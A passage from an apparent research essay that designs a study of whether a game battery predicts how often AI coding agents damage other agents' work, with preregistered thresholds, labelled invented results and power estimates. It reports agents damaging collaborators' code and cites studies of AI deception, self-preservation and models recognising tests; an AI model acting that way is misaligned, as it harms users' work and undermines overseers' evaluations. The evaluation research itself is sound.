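| Halfway between its predecessor's rate and the average | 1.61-fold |
| Rate predicted from capability alone | 1.69-fold |
| Halfway forecast adjusted for capability | 1.58-fold |

With a 1.73-fold error, the actual rate would typically be about 7% or 2.3% when the forecast was 4%. Copying the predecessor's rate does no better here than using the overall average, because an unusually high or low rate tends to be less extreme in the next model. The halfway forecast allows for this and is more accurate. If the researchers compared the battery only with the predecessor's rate, they could easily overstate what the games add.

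No predecessor's rate is available for the four models from new developers. The battery would be most useful for these models, but four are too few to show whether it works.

### Three readings, with thresholds set beforehand

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that agent leaderboard rankings carry over poorly to new conditions. They set a useful precedent by publishing numerical criteria for refuting their position. One criterion is the correlation between familiar and new conditions, which their position requires to be below 0.85.

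Their evidence also shows why the choice of threshold matters. In a competition, 13 teams' public and hidden rankings had a correlation of −0.13, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45. This rules out a correlation of 0.85, but it can't distinguish a useless leaderboard from one with a modest correlation of 0.30. A study of the game battery therefore needs a third possible conclusion besides success and failure:

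- *Support.* The odds ratio is 0.80 or lower, its 95% interval lies entirely below 1, and adding the battery to the best baseline reduces the error for the later models.
- *No support.* The whole interval lies above 0.80, so the study has ruled out an effect large enough to be useful.
- *Too little data.* Any other result.

These invented results show each reading:

| | Study A | Study B | Study C |
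|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 95% interval | 0.58–0.85 | 0.84–1.24 | 0.72–1.07 |
| Error for later models, best baseline | 1.58-fold | 1.58-fold | 1.58-fold |
| Error for later models, battery added | 1.46-fold | 1.60-fold | 1.56-fold |
| Reading | Support | No support | Too little data |

After Study A, a firm could use the battery to choose between coding agents on this kind of platform, though it still wouldn't know why high scorers do less damage. After Study B, it should ignore the battery for this purpose. Study C's data fit both a useful battery and a useless one, but this is the study researchers would be most tempted to present as a success, because its estimate is in the predicted direction and the error for later models fell slightly.

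How likely is each reading? With 36 models and the spread of damage rates assumed above, the standard error of *β* is about 0.10. Before the check on later models, the chances are:

| True odds ratio | Equivalent correlation | Support | No support | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1% | 61% | 38% |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 27% | 9% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 91% | Under 0.1% | 9% |

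The study would rarely lead researchers to endorse a useless battery of games. But if the games predicted damage about as well as cognitive tests predict job performance (a correlation of about 0.31), the study would most likely be inconclusive for lack of data. Observing more encounters would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 0.10 to about 0.09. Doubling the number of models would reduce it to about 0.07. The researchers should therefore register in advance how they would add models, perhaps from a second platform, and how they would combine the results, so that they can't keep adding models until the result looks good.

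### A cheaper version for outside researchers

A university group without a platform could run the same battery on 24 open-weight models and replace the customers with a sandbox. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* offers a template. Each of its cases has a starting codebase, two or more separate requirements, and acceptance tests for each requirement, so the group could check whether a partner's work survived.

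Public pull request records could supply realistic cases. In the collection behind *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, 79% of 33,596 agent pull requests were open at the same time as another. The group could rebuild 100 of the conflicts and assign models to the two sides at random. It shouldn't just compare the recorded damage, because the records list products rather than models and most overlapping changes came from a single product.

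Random assignment is easy in a sandbox, so the group could learn whether the battery is reliable, whether it adds anything to capability scores and whether it predicts damage in a more realistic test. A clear failure would be a good reason not to spend 90 days of a platform's time on the full study. A success would leave several claims without support:

- *How often deployed agents damage work.* The researchers picked cases with conflicts, so the sandbox rate says nothing about the usual rate.
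- *How agents behave over 90 days.* Real users step in, change their instructions and complain, while a sandbox run may last an hour.
- *How leading commercial models behave.* The group could pay to test some of them, but usually not before release.
- *Whether the battery predicts conduct in real use.* The sandbox is another test, and models may recognize it as one.

The last gap is common in research on AI safety. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and found none with high external validity, meaning strong grounds to expect the same result in real deployment. They think responsible researchers may never be able to meet that standard for the most dangerous properties. Damage to backed-up code is a more manageable risk, so a field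 study is possible here in principle.

Public data can still carry some information about deployment. When Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations instead of OpenAI's private ones, they were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. They could check this only because OpenAI had the real misbehavior rates. To find out whether its sandbox predicts as well, an outside group would need a platform to release at least a damage rate for each model.
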